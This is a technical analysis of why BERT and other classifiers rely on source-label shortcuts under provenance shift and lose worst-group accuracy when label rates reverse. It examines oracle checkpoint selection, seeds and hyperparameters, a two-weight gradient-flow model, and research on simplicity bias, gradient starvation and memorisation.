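| MIMIC-Location | 37% ± 6 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| HateSpeech | 51% ± 5 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-SubpopBench | 28% ± 2 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| MultiNLI | 36% ± 5 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Civilcomments | 51% ± 5 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

After the reversal, a model that predicted from the source alone would have a WGA of 20%, and random guessing would score 50%. ERM scored below random guessing on three of the six datasets and about level with it on two more. On MIMIC-SubpopBench, ERM scored only eight points above the source-only model.

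SHAC is the exception. A WGA of 83% is not a collapse, and none of the 17 other training methods in the comparison averaged more than 87% on this dataset, so a better checkpoint had little room to help. The pooled and within-source AUPRC are also almost equal, which suggests that the source hardly affected the ranking of the notes.

The SHAC task is probably easy enough that the model has little need for a shortcut. Ding and colleagues explain in their study of the corpus that it keeps only the social-history section of each note, where clinicians record drug use. Earlier results with simpler classifiers fit this explanation. When Ding and colleagues varied the ratio of positive rates between sources, the scores of a classifier that records only which words appear fell about 60% as steeply on SHAC as on HateSpeech. A little under half of the texts in the samples compared were positive.

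On the two mortality datasets, by contrast, the models learned little about which patients would die. Their within-source AUPRC is 0.57 and 0.54, barely better than random. Predicting death from the first two days of notes is hard, and BERT may not have seen much of each note. Tan and colleagues report a maximum length of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) when they describe the speed of their experiments, and hospital notes are often longer. On MIMIC-Location, even training on data with no link between source and label raised OOD WGA only to 47%. We therefore can't conclude from the low ERM scores on these datasets that a good solution existed and training missed it.

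MultiNLI and Civilcomments give clearer evidence that a shortcut did harm. The models ranked examples within each source fairly well (0.67 and 0.84), but the scores fell to 0.49 and 0.66 when the sources were pooled. The models had learned something useful about the label, but using the source made them worse at ranking examples from different sources against each other. HateSpeech shows a smaller difference of the same kind.

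### How much of training the oracle could see

Ten checkpoints give a coarse view of a training run, especially on the smaller datasets. SHAC had about 1,300 training notes, and each step used 64. If the checkpoints were evenly spaced, the first came after 50 steps, or 3,200 examples, which is about two and a half passes through the training set. The same calculation gives about six passes for MIMIC-Location and three for MIMIC-SubpopBench.

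The experiment would have missed a model that relied on the source less during those first passes. The late first checkpoint may also partly explain why in-distribution WGA looks high from the start. The problem is smaller for the other three datasets, where the first checkpoint came between half and three quarters of the way through the first pass. These include MultiNLI and Civilcomments, where the evidence of a harmful shortcut is clearest, so the search for an early robust model was more thorough on those two datasets.

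Early stopping may also have excluded later models. If validation WGA was highest at the first checkpoint, the run would have ended at the fourth, and the oracle would have had four candidates instead of ten. Tan and colleagues rescaled the horizontal axis of their plots to run from 0 to 1 on every dataset, so the plots do not show how many steps each curve covers. They also would not show any recovery in OOD accuracy that further training might have produced.

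Oracle selection also covered only one combination of hyperparameters per dataset. Tan and colleagues had trained 16, which at ten checkpoints each would give up to 160 candidates, but they drew their curves from the combination with the best validation WGA. One of the other 15 might have scored worse on validation data but better after the reversal. It is also unclear exactly which settings they tried, because two of the six chosen learning rates are slightly below the range stated in the paper.

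One side experiment suggests that the settings could matter. Tan and colleagues reran ERM on five datasets with default hyperparameters and without equal numbers from each source in every batch. OOD WGA rose from 51% to 58% on Civilcomments and fell from 51% to 42% on HateSpeech, while the other three scores changed by at most three points. They describe the new scores as within the range of the main results, although the two larger differences exceed one standard deviation. Some of this may be luck, and the rerun changed both the hyperparameters and the batching. Still, the two larger differences are big enough to justify scoring more than one combination of settings on the OOD test set.

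A wider search would not take much computing time. Tan and colleagues report that ERM takes an average of 0.58 seconds per step on an NVIDIA A100 chip, so a 500-step run takes about five minutes. Training all 16 combinations on SHAC would take less than an hour and a half, plus the time needed to score the checkpoints. Someone could save a checkpoint every few steps, turn off early stopping and report the best OOD score for every combination.

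### Differences between random seeds

An oracle could also choose among the five seeds. Tan and colleagues found that runs with similar in-distribution WGA could have quite different OOD WGA, and they warn that the first may not predict the second. Five runs are too few to rule out a relationship, since a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. But because OOD WGA varied between runs, one run could, by luck, have been much more robust than the average.

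The reported standard deviations suggest that even the best of five runs would not have been robust enough. The best of five independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. For the validation-selected checkpoints, that would raise the expected OOD WGA from 37% to about 44% on MIMIC-Location and from 36% to about 42% on MultiNLI, both still below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Some of the gain would also disappear on new data, because each source contributed only about 170 examples to the MIMIC-Location test set.

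### One model and one direction of shift

All the results come from BERT-base, and a larger model might find the genuine evidence more easily. However, the best earlier test of this idea found no clear improvement from a tenfold increase in size. Ding and colleagues compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters by measuring how steeply their scores changed with the shift, where a slope of zero would mean that the shift had no effect. On HateSpeech, with 44% of texts positive, the slopes were −0.039, −0.038 and −0.040. On SHAC, with 48% positive, they were −0.024, −0.022 and −0.027.

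That study did not fine-tune Llama 2, whereas Tan and colleagues adjusted the whole network. Ding's dissertation does include RoBERTa and Llama 2 models fine-tuned on SHAC and HateSpeech with several different links between source and label. Its main purpose was to test ways of correcting for the source.

Tan and colleagues also trained every model with the higher positive rate in the same source. They expect similar results in the other direction unless one source is harder to classify, but they recommend that future tests cover both. The Llama 2 study also offers some support for this expectation, because reversing which source had more positive examples in training produced roughly mirror-image results.

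The strength of the shift was fixed as well. In the full SHAC corpus, the Washington notes are about twice as likely to be positive as the MIMIC-III notes. The experiment made one source four times as likely to be positive as the other, then reversed the ratio completely. The natural ratio in HateSpeech is close to four, but neither of its sources has a positive rate above one half. With only two sources, two labels and equal totals, the experiment isolates provenance shift well, but its scores don't estimate the loss in an ordinary deployment. If a hospital's label rates move only part of the way towards a reversal, a model that relies on the source should lose less accuracy than these models did.

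## Why does accuracy fall when only the link between source and label has changed?

When two hospitals swap their rates of positive notes, a trained model's accuracy falls because the swap changes how common each combination of hospital and label is. The model and the kinds of notes stay the same. A model that predicts partly from the hospital is least accurate on the combinations that were rare in training, and these make up most of the notes after the swap.

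Tan and colleagues report lower WGA after the reversal on all six datasets, probably because their groups are sources rather than cells. If accuracy within each cell stays the same, the lowest accuracy over the cells does too, and WGA computed over cells would not change. The choice of groups also affects how much an oracle could gain by choosing a checkpoint.

### How the shortcut goes wrong

Tan and colleagues split a source-based prediction into two steps. The model infers the source from features unrelated to the label, such as a note's template, and then applies that source's label rate:

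P(Y | features) = Σ P(Y | Z) × P(Z | features),

where the sum runs over the sources. Suppose a template makes it 90% likely that a note comes from hospital A, where 80% of notes are positive, rather than hospital B, where 20% are. In training, the chance that the note is positive is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. After the swap it is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%. The model still recognises the template perfectly well, but it goes on using 74%.

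The note's content also affects the prediction. If its wording is twice as common in negative notes as in positive ones, the odds of a positive label halve from 74:26 to 37:26, or a 59% chance, so the model calls the note positive. That is the best guess under the original rates, but under the swapped rates the true chance of a positive label is 15%.

The shortcut therefore pushes the model towards a hospital's usual label when a note is unclear, which raises accuracy in the common cells and lowers it in the rare ones. Real models show large gaps of this kind. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Chen and colleagues) describes a classifier for toxic online comments that was 92.6% accurate on average but only 69.2% accurate on non-toxic comments that mention Black people.

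### From cells to sources

Let p be the share of hospital A's notes that are positive, P(Y=1 | Z=A). Let a₊ be the model's accuracy on A's positive notes and a₋ its accuracy on A's negative notes. Its accuracy at hospital A is then

p × a₊ + (1 − p) × a₋.

Resampling the notes changes p but not a₊ or a₋, apart from sampling error. If p falls by 60 percentage points, accuracy at the hospital falls by 0.6 × (a₊ − a₋).

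Suppose a model is right on 90% of notes in the two common cells (positive at A, negative at B) and on 40% in the two rare cells. At the original rates, its accuracy at hospital A is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80%. After the swap, it is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50%. The accuracies at hospital B are the same by symmetry, so these figures are also the per-source WGA.

| log α | Positive rate at A | Per-source WGA | Cell-level WGA | Best straight line |
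|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 91% | 85% | 40% | 88% |
| 0.6 (training) | 80% | 80% | 40% | 79% |
| 0 | 50% | 65% | 40% | 65% |
| −0.6 (reversed) | 20% | 50% | 40% | 51% |
| −1.0 | 9% | 45% | 40% | 42% |

Cell-level WGA is 40% in every row. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2023) describes this kind of shift in general terms, treating training and test data as mixtures of the same groups in different proportions. A mixture's accuracy is a weighted average of its groups' accuracies, so it can't be lower than the accuracy of the worst group. In the example, per-source accuracy approaches 40% as the rare cells make up more of the data, but never falls below that.

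Users could still notice a change when cell-level WGA stays constant. At the original rates, 86% of the notes from hospital A that the model labels positive are positive. After the swap, only 27% are, because false alarms now come from a much larger group of negative notes. Yang and colleagues found a related problem when comparing models. Those with higher WGA tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that a larger share of the predictions for at least one label were wrong.

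### Which groups the 2026 experiment used

Benchmarks differ in what they count as a group. Yang and colleagues' SubpopBench forms groups by combining an attribute with a label, so its groups correspond to cells. WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts, typically judges a model by its worst performance over test domains, which are closer to sources. Tan and colleagues built their toolkit partly on both, but they cite SubpopBench when they explain how they select models by WGA, which suggests that their groups are cells.

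Their own description suggests instead that the groups in WGA are sources. They calculate metrics for each source separately, as averages and at the "worst" level, which most naturally means the worst source. Their version of GroupDRO, a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss, also uses sources as its groups. The code documentation doesn't make the grouping clear. The toolkit's public page lists its methods and datasets without defining WGA, and LinguisticAnomalies' *DeconDTN*, the research group's earlier code for splitting datasets, explains how to create a shift but not how to group the scores.

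The results are the best evidence that Tan and colleagues' WGA is per-source accuracy rather than cell-level accuracy. They tested each trained model on a series of test sets with log α from −1 to 1, and WGA followed the shift closely. Cell-level WGA for a fixed model should show no such trend. Small samples could distort cell-level WGA, but probably in the opposite direction. The cells where the model does badly are smallest in the in-distribution test set, so noise would tend to lower the worst score there, not in the OOD set. The per-source reading is still an inference, but it fits the evidence much better than the cell-level one.

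### Why WGA is nearly a straight line against log α

Because the experiment keeps labels and sources evenly balanced, the positive rates of the two sources add up to one, and α = p / (1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−log α)).

This curve is S-shaped but almost straight in the middle. In the 90/40 example, per-source WGA is 40 + 50p, so it has the same shape. Between log α = −1 and 1, the best straight line drops about 23 points per unit of log α and accounts for about 99% of the variation in the scores (R² ≈ 0.99).

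Tan and colleagues report R² values of 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 for the three datasets divided by source. We would expect values somewhat below 0.99 because their lines cover several training runs that differ from one another, and each test score contains sampling error. The two sources may also differ in difficulty, which would bend the line where one replaces the other as the worst-performing source.

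They conclude that α is a strong indicator of OOD performance. For a fixed model, though, most of this relationship follows from how they built the test sets. Any model that does better in the common cells than in the rare ones will give a similar curve, whatever the network or task. R² also doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses, since the results can fit a line equally well whether the model loses three points or thirty.

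A model that relies on the hospital is most accurate when the hospital is most informative about the label, which need not be where the test data most resemble the training data. In the example, accuracy is 80% at the training value of α but 85% at log α = 1, where the old link between hospital and label is even stronger. This differs slightly from Tan and colleagues' suggestion that scores are higher when the test α is closer to the training α.

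### Equal scores before the shift, different scores after

The cell arithmetic also shows how in-distribution WGA could be such a poor guide to OOD WGA across the five random seeds. All three models below score 80% at the original rates:

| Accuracy in common cells | Accuracy in rare cells | WGA at original rates | WGA after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 80% | 35% |
| 90% | 40% | 80% | 50% |
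| 85% | 60% | 80% | 65% |

At the original rates, common cells count four times as much as rare ones. A model that loses one point of accuracy in the common cells and gains four in the rare ones therefore keeps the same score, but it scores three points higher after the swap. In this symmetric case, OOD WGA equals in-distribution WGA minus 0.6 times the accuracy gap between common and rare cells.

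Whether the two scores rise together depends on how the training runs differ. If some runs are better at reading the notes, they will tend to score higher both before and after the swap. If the runs differ mainly in how much they rely on the hospital, those that score higher before the swap may score lower after it. A mix of these differences could produce the weak relationship that Tan and colleagues saw.

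In-distribution WGA is used to compare different models on the same two test sets, while α is used to follow one model across many test sets, so it is also misleading to treat them as rival predictors. A developer can choose among the three models in the table by their accuracy in the rare cells, but not by α.

### What an oracle adds to validation data

If the measure is cell-level worst-group accuracy (WGA) and only the label rates have changed, the validation set and the shifted test set estimate the same four accuracies. The only advantages of choosing a checkpoint on the test set are then the luck of picking the highest of several noisy scores and a larger sample of the rare cells.

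The second advantage can be substantial. SHAC's validation set had about 430 notes, so each rare cell would have contained about 43. In a test set of the same size, the reversal would raise that to about 173. For a true accuracy of 40%, the standard error of the accuracy measured in each cell would fall from 7.5 percentage points to 3.7. An oracle would therefore be less likely to reject a good checkpoint because of chance errors on a few notes.

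A developer could get the same precision by holding back more rare-cell notes from the original sources, which requires source labels but no data from after the shift. However, rare notes are also valuable for training. SHAC's training set had only about 130 in each rare cell, so moving many of them to the validation set might make model selection more reliable but the models themselves worse.

For per-source WGA, oracle selection also uses the new label rates. The three models in the last table would get the same ordinary validation score, while oracle selection would choose the third. But a developer with source labels could see that the third model is best in the rare cells.

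Yang and colleagues tested ways to decide when to stop training if source labels are unavailable. They compared each with an oracle that picked the checkpoint with the highest cell-level worst-group accuracy (WGA) on the test set. Choosing the checkpoint by the lowest accuracy for any label, regardless of source, gave a WGA 2.4 points lower than the oracle's on average over twelve datasets. Choosing by overall accuracy gave one 10.2 points lower.

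The first figure, 6.9 points, came from CXRMultisite, a chest X-ray dataset in which 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy ones from another. The rarest combination of hospital and diagnosis makes up 0.2% of the training images. If the validation set had the same proportions, it contained only about 34 such images out of almost 20,000, so part of the oracle's lead was probably luck.

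### Testing a model at many values of log α

Tan and colleagues recommend a stress test before deployment that measures how quickly WGA falls as log α changes. The test has to keep the totals fixed, because otherwise a change in the overall share of positive notes could be mistaken for an effect of the source.

LinguisticAnomalies' code does this by solving for the label rates. If c is the overall positive rate and m is hospital A's share of the notes, the rates for a chosen α are

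rate at B = c / (1 − m + mα), and rate at A = α × rate at B.

In the example that comes with the code, the two sources have positive rates of 50% and 10% in training, and the first supplies 30% of the data. The overall rate is therefore 22% and α is 5. To keep the same overall rate with an α of 3, a test set needs rates of about 41% and 14%.

Reweighting the four cell accuracies gives the whole curve from all the available examples, without a new sample for each value of α. It also avoids the straight line's errors outside the range used to fit it. At log α = 2, the line for the 90/40 model predicts an impossible accuracy of 111%, while reweighting gives 90%.

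The test should cover both positive and negative values of log α. Suppose a model ignores the hospital but is right on 90% of positive notes and 70% of negative ones. Its per-source WGA is 80% when the hospitals have equal rates and 74% when log α is either 0.6 or −0.6, because one hospital then has a larger share of the harder, negative notes. A developer who looked only at the range from 0 to 0.6 might blame the shortcut for the drop. If the model ignores the source, the curve is the same on both sides of zero. Overall accuracy is an easier check, because it stays at 80% throughout.

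Tan and colleagues prove a matching result. If a model's prediction is independent of the source once the label is known, changing the label rates within each source does not change the model's average loss, as long as the overall label rate stays the same.

Tan and colleagues also suggest that, after deployment, a hospital could label some incoming notes, estimate α and read the expected accuracy from the fitted line. With 50 labelled notes from each of two hospitals at the reversed rates, the standard error of log α is about 0.13, or 3 points of accuracy on the 90/40 line. Counting the model's errors on the same 100 notes would give a standard error of 5 points, so the estimate from α is more precise, but only if the line is accurate. With a validation set the size of SHAC's, the predicted accuracy at each hospital after a reversal would have a standard error of about 6 points, mostly because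 the rare cells contain few notes.

These estimates all assume that the notes within each cell stay the same, but a real shift may change them too. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, the notes record discussions of what care patients want near the end of life. One site stops concentrating on high-risk patients, and another opens a new wing for intensive care planning. Both changes alter the label rates, but they could also bring different patients and different ways of writing about them. A test that only reweights old notes can't detect the resulting errors, so the hospital would still need to check the model on some new notes.

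## Why might no point in training avoid the shortcut?

Oracle selection can only choose among the models that training produces. A network might be able to read the notes well and ignore the hospital, but training may never come near the parameters that would make it do so. A shortcut is often easy to learn early, and it can still lower the training loss late in training, after the model has also learned the genuine evidence. Whether both hold depends on the data and the training settings, so some runs do produce a robust model at some point.

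### Why more of the same data does not correct the shortcut

Tan and colleagues describe a source-based prediction in two steps. The model identifies the hospital from the note's template, P(Z | X), then predicts the label from that hospital's label rate, P(Y | Z). The steps can be separated because, among notes from the same hospital, the template adds no information about the label. The swap changes each hospital's label rate but not how well the template identifies the hospital.

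All the training notes come from before the swap, so every batch supports the same rates of 80% and 20%. Even the notes in the rare cells fit those rates, since a rate of 80% means that one note in five has the other label. Further training can make the model better at recognising the hospital, but the data contains no evidence against the old rates.

We cannot tell from this account how much a model relies on the hospital when it can also read the note, or how that reliance changes during training. We can calculate both exactly for a model with only two weights.

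### A model with two weights

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, each half the time. The model sees two numbers. The first is a core feature, meaning one whose link with the label persists after the shift. It equals the label plus random noise from a normal distribution with variance 1, and it stands for the content of the note. The second is the shortcut, which is +1 for hospital A and −1 for hospital B. It agrees with the label 80% of the time, as in the two-hospital example. The model computes

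f = w_c × core + w_s × shortcut

and calls a note positive if f is above zero.

Both weights start at zero and follow gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. The loss is half the average squared difference between f and y. The averages it depends on are simple: core × label averages 1, shortcut × label averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, core × shortcut also averages 0.6, and the squares of the two features average 2 and 1. The weights therefore change at the rates

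dw_c/dt = 1 − 2w_c − 0.6w_s
dw_s/dt = 0.6 − 0.6w_c − w_s.

Both weights start at zero, where w_s grows 0.6 times as fast as w_c, so the ratio r = w_s/w_c starts at 0.6. It then rises steadily to about 0.94 at the end of training, when both weights stop changing at w_c ≈ 0.39 and w_s ≈ 0.37.

The model is right with probability Φ(1 + r) when the shortcut agrees with the label, and Φ(1 − r) when it disagrees, as for a positive note from hospital B. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

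| Training time t | Ratio w_s/w_c | Accuracy where the shortcut misleads | Accuracy at original rates | Accuracy at swapped rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 0.60 | 66% | 88.7% | 71% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 61% | 88.8% | 68% |
| 3 | 0.88 | 55% | 88.6% | 63% |
| End of training | 0.94 | 52% | 88.4% | 61% |
| Core feature only (never reached) | 0 | 84% | 84.1% | 84% |

An oracle would choose the first checkpoint, which scores ten points higher than the last one at the swapped rates. No stopping time does better, yet the first checkpoint is still 13 points worse than a model that uses only the core feature. Ordinary validation would hardly distinguish the checkpoints, because their scores at the original rates differ by less than half a point.

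The core-only model fits the training data less well, so training doesn't move towards it. That model is more than four points less accurate at the original rates. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for a wider class of regression models trained by ERM, where relying on a shortcut can improve performance on data like the training data.

### When later checkpoints are better

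If the notes are clearer, with the variance of the noise in the core feature reduced to 0.25, the ratio still starts at 0.6 because the first step depends only on how each feature correlates with the label. This time, though, it falls to about 0.23 during training. Accuracy on examples where the shortcut is misleading rises from 79% to 94%, so the last checkpoint is the best. It still uses the shortcut a little, and a model that used only the core feature would get 98%.

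If the core feature's noise has variance σ², the final ratio is 0.6σ²/0.64. This equals the starting ratio when σ² is 0.64, which is also the variance of the shortcut among notes with the same label. The model's relative reliance on the shortcut grows during training if the core feature is noisier than that, and shrinks if it is less noisy.

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, found a similar dependence on noise in a two-layer linear network that predicts a number. In their model, the lowest training loss gives the core feature a share of

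η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

of the total weight, where η_c² and η_s² are the noise variances associated with the core feature and the shortcut. With equal noise, each gets half. The core feature gets all the weight only if it has no noise.

How fast the model learns each feature also matters. Suppose the core feature has its original noise level, and we double the whole feature, noise included. It still carries the same information, and training ends with the same predictions. But gradient descent learns larger features faster, so the starting ratio, converted back to the original units, is only 0.15.

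| Version of the example | Starting ratio | Final ratio | Accuracy where the shortcut misleads: start | End | Core only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance 1 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 66% | 52% | 84% |
| Noise variance 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 79% | 94% | 98% |
| Noise variance 1, core feature doubled | 0.15 | 0.94 | 80% | 52% | 84% |

In the third version, oracle selection nearly solves the problem because the first checkpoint comes within four points of the core-only model's accuracy. Ordinary training then loses most of that accuracy. Checkpoint selection can therefore be almost enough for one problem and clearly inadequate for another, even when both have the same label rates and equally informative features.

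### Simplicity bias

Some features are much easier for a neural network to learn than others, even though they have no fixed scale. Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strong this bias is by building datasets in which several features could each predict the label perfectly.

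Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in a boundary between the classes. A linear feature needs one, with positive examples on one side and negative on the other. In a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands, so the boundary needs four pieces. They trained several kinds of network and shuffled features across the test examples to find out which features the networks used. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the AUPRC from 1.0 to 0.5, the level of random guessing. Shuffling all the slab features had no effect, even in a dataset with 249 slab features and one linear feature.

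Image networks behaved the same way. Shah and colleagues stacked pictures of handwritten digits on top of pictures of vehicles, so that a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard architectures used only the digits, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

In the test most relevant to model selection, Shah and colleagues combined a linear feature that was 95% predictive with 7-slab features that were 100% predictive. Small networks trained on the slab features alone reached 100% test accuracy. When the linear feature was also present, the networks used only that feature and scored about 95%. The researchers had searched over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and picked the networks with the best validation accuracy. A network that used the slab features would have scored higher even on ordinary validation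 data and been selected, so the search evidently produced no such network. Shah and colleagues caution that other variants of the training procedure might still succeed.

The data source may often be a simple feature in this sense, since even a tiny network could distinguish Liu and He's image collections. But the experiments on slabs and stacked images use an unusually sharp contrast between simple and complex features, and the evidence for a clinical label may also include simple features, such as the name of a drug.

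Recent theory explains why networks learn simple features first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) both use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats a very wide network as linear in its parameters. Under their assumptions about the data, the network learns the shortcut faster than the core features. The second paper infers from this early lead that the shortcut's effect will be evident throughout training. That is plausible, but an early lead is a poor guide to how large the effect will be later, as the low-noise version of the two-weight example shows.

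In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyzed the training of a two-layer network without that approximation. The label in their problem depends on whether two inputs, each +1 or −1, differ. Neither input is informative alone, so the network has to learn how they combine. A third input is a simple shortcut that agrees with the label in most examples. They proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the network on one small batch at a time, learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. The shortcut's growth then suppresses learning of the other two inputs. By the time a network without the shortcut would have learned the true rule, this network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on examples where it doesn't.

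The full proof only covers extreme correlations, in which the share of misleading examples shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a constant share, such as the 20% in the two-hospital example, LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the shortcut in a separate group of neurons. Later checkpoints should then be better than early ones but still have the shortcut.

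### Gradient starvation

A shortcut can also slow the learning of other features by making the training examples too easy. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) calls this gradient starvation. Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy loss, which scales each example's effect on the weights by one minus the probability the model gives to the correct label. This factor is about 0.5 at the start of training. If the shortcut raises the probability to 0.98, the factor falls to 0.02, and the network learns little else from that example.

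*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) proves a version of this for two features of unequal strength in a linearised network. When the same examples contain both features, strengthening the stronger one lowers the network's final response to the weaker one.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated the problem with Colored MNIST, in which a network learns to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one set of training images, 90% in another, and 10% in the test images. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that uses only the digit can't exceed 75% accuracy. A network trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test set, while one trained the same way on grey images scored 73.0% on the test set. When they removed the digits and left only the colour, the ERM network still predicted with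 complete confidence and was right 9.4% of the time.

All the methods in that comparison could use the test data to tune their hyperparameters, so ERM failed even with oracle hyperparameter selection. But the scores come from networks trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), and an earlier checkpoint could have been better. The failure could also have a cause other than starvation. Colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does, so the loss would favour colour even if the network learned both equally fast. Gradient descent could still find a robust solution, since the network scored 68.4% when Pezeshki and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on large outputs.

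Starvation should be milder in the two-hospital example. A model that has learned only the hospital settles at 80% confidence, because it is wrong on one note in five. The pull is then 0.2 on the notes it gets right and 0.8 on the others. The average is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32,

compared with 0.5 at the start. The notes therefore still push the model to learn from their content. If the hospital predicted the label 99% of the time, the average would be only 0.02. Starvation is thus a better explanation for failures with nearly perfect shortcuts than for failures at the 80:20 rates in the 2026 experiment.

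### Why longer training may not remove the shortcut

When the core feature is noisy, a model can predict better by also using a shortcut, because the shortcut adds information. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied why models still rely on shortcuts when a simple linear boundary on the core features predicts the label perfectly and the shortcut is right only some of the time. They found two causes, which they call statistical and geometric skew.

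Statistical skew comes from the larger number of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. Take the two-weight model again, but remove the noise, so that the core feature equals the label, and use the exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a share p of examples, gradient flow from zero gives

w_c + w_s = ln(1 + 2pt) and w_c − w_s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

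With p = 0.8, the ratio of shortcut to core weight starts at 0.6, as before. It falls to 0.28 at t = 10, to 0.10 at t = 1,000 and to 0.05 at t = 1,000,000. The model learns the correlation in its first steps, when all examples affect the gradient equally. The gradients that could remove the correlation shrink as the loss falls, so halving the ratio from 0.10 to 0.05 takes a thousand times as much training. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t in any of their easy tasks without geometric skew, and more slowly for stronger correlations.

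A small leftover weight on the shortcut isn't always harmful. In this noiseless case, the model classifies every example correctly at every step because the core weight is always larger. It makes errors only if the shortcut is stronger at test time than in training, or the core evidence is weaker.

Nagarajan and colleagues isolated statistical skew in real networks by duplicating images. They began with two copies of each image, one in which an added shortcut agreed with the label and one in which it did not. They then repeated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others by ten to one, which changed how often images appeared without adding new ones. This made networks more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut, both for a fully connected network on handwritten digits and for a larger image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

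Geometric skew can persist however long training lasts. When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, long training moves it towards the boundary with the widest margin, which needs the smallest weights. Fitting more images takes larger weights, because a larger set contains more difficult cases. A classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the majority and core features only for the minority. Nagarajan and colleagues show that the shortcut weight is at least 1 − 2√q, where q is the ratio of the size of the core weights needed for the minority alone to the size needed for all the data. If q is 0.04, the shortcut weight is at least 0.6.

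They also proved that linear models do not rely on the shortcut in these easy tasks once both skews are gone. They expect additional causes in harder tasks and deep networks, and conclude that no single mechanism explains every failure.

### Memorising the rare cells

A large network can fit every training example by using a shortcut and memorising the examples the shortcut gets wrong. In the two-hospital example, the shortcut of predicting from the hospital is wrong on 200 of the 1,000 training notes. The model that reads only the content is 75% accurate, so it is wrong on 250. If a network has to memorise whatever its main rule gets wrong, it has 50 fewer notes to memorise when that rule uses the hospital.

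*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) develops this argument for linear models with many noise features that they can use for memorising. The squared size of the weights a model needs grows with the number of minority examples if it relies on the shortcut, and with the size of the whole training set if it relies on a noisier core feature. Training favours small weights, so it favours the shortcut when the minority is small and the core feature is noisy. The paper's theorem shows that a large enough model is wrong on at least two thirds of the worst cell in an extreme case where the minority makes up at most one example in 2,001.

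They also varied the size of real models on two image tasks. In CelebA the label is blond or non-blond hair, which correlates with gender, and in Waterbirds it is the type of bird, which correlates with the background. The third dataset was synthetic. The table gives the test error in the worst cell.

| Dataset | Best small model | Large models with no training errors |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | More than 60% |
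| Waterbirds | 26.6% | At least 42.4% |
| Synthetic data | 28.5% | About 55% |

When Sagawa and colleagues removed the information in the shortcut from the synthetic data, larger models stopped doing worse. This is good evidence that the harm came from the shortcut and not from size alone.

Unlike plain ERM, Sagawa and colleagues' training method gave every cell the same total weight in the loss. This should discourage the shortcut, but it failed in large models because they memorised training examples. With plain ERM, models of every size did badly on the worst cell, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation under standard training. In Pezeshki and colleagues' test on CelebA, for example, ERM was right on 94.6% of images overall but on only 40.4% of those in the worst cell, blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training images.

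Memorisation makes a late recovery less likely. Once the network fits the rare examples individually, their loss is close to zero and they no longer move it towards a better rule. Its training accuracy in the rare cells also looks perfect, so the problem does not show up in training scores.

In the 2026 experiment, a full 500-step run would have gone through SHAC's training notes about 25 times, so BERT had plenty of opportunity to memorise them. On MultiNLI and Civilcomments, however, the gap between in-distribution and OOD accuracy appeared before the end of the first pass, so early reliance on the shortcut probably matters more on those datasets.

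### Runs that do escape the shortcut

These mechanisms explain how every checkpoint can fail, but they don't imply that every checkpoint must. Chou and Hoang (2026) give a counterexample in *When Data Imbalance Helps*. They trained very small transformers, the same type of network as BERT, on sequences of five whole numbers from 0 to 19. The true label is whether the sum is odd or even. The shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even, and it agrees with the label in a chosen share of the training sequences.

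Chou and Hoang tested each run on 2,048 sequences for which the shortcut gave the wrong label. They logged results every 100 epochs for 15,000 epochs and counted a run as successful if it classified all the sequences correctly at any logged point. This criterion amounts to oracle checkpoint selection with about 150 candidates per run.

None of 30 one-layer networks with a single attention head succeeded when the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time. An attention head combines information from different positions in the sequence. With two layers and two heads, 23 of 30 networks succeeded on the same task. A negative result for one network may therefore not hold for a slightly larger one.

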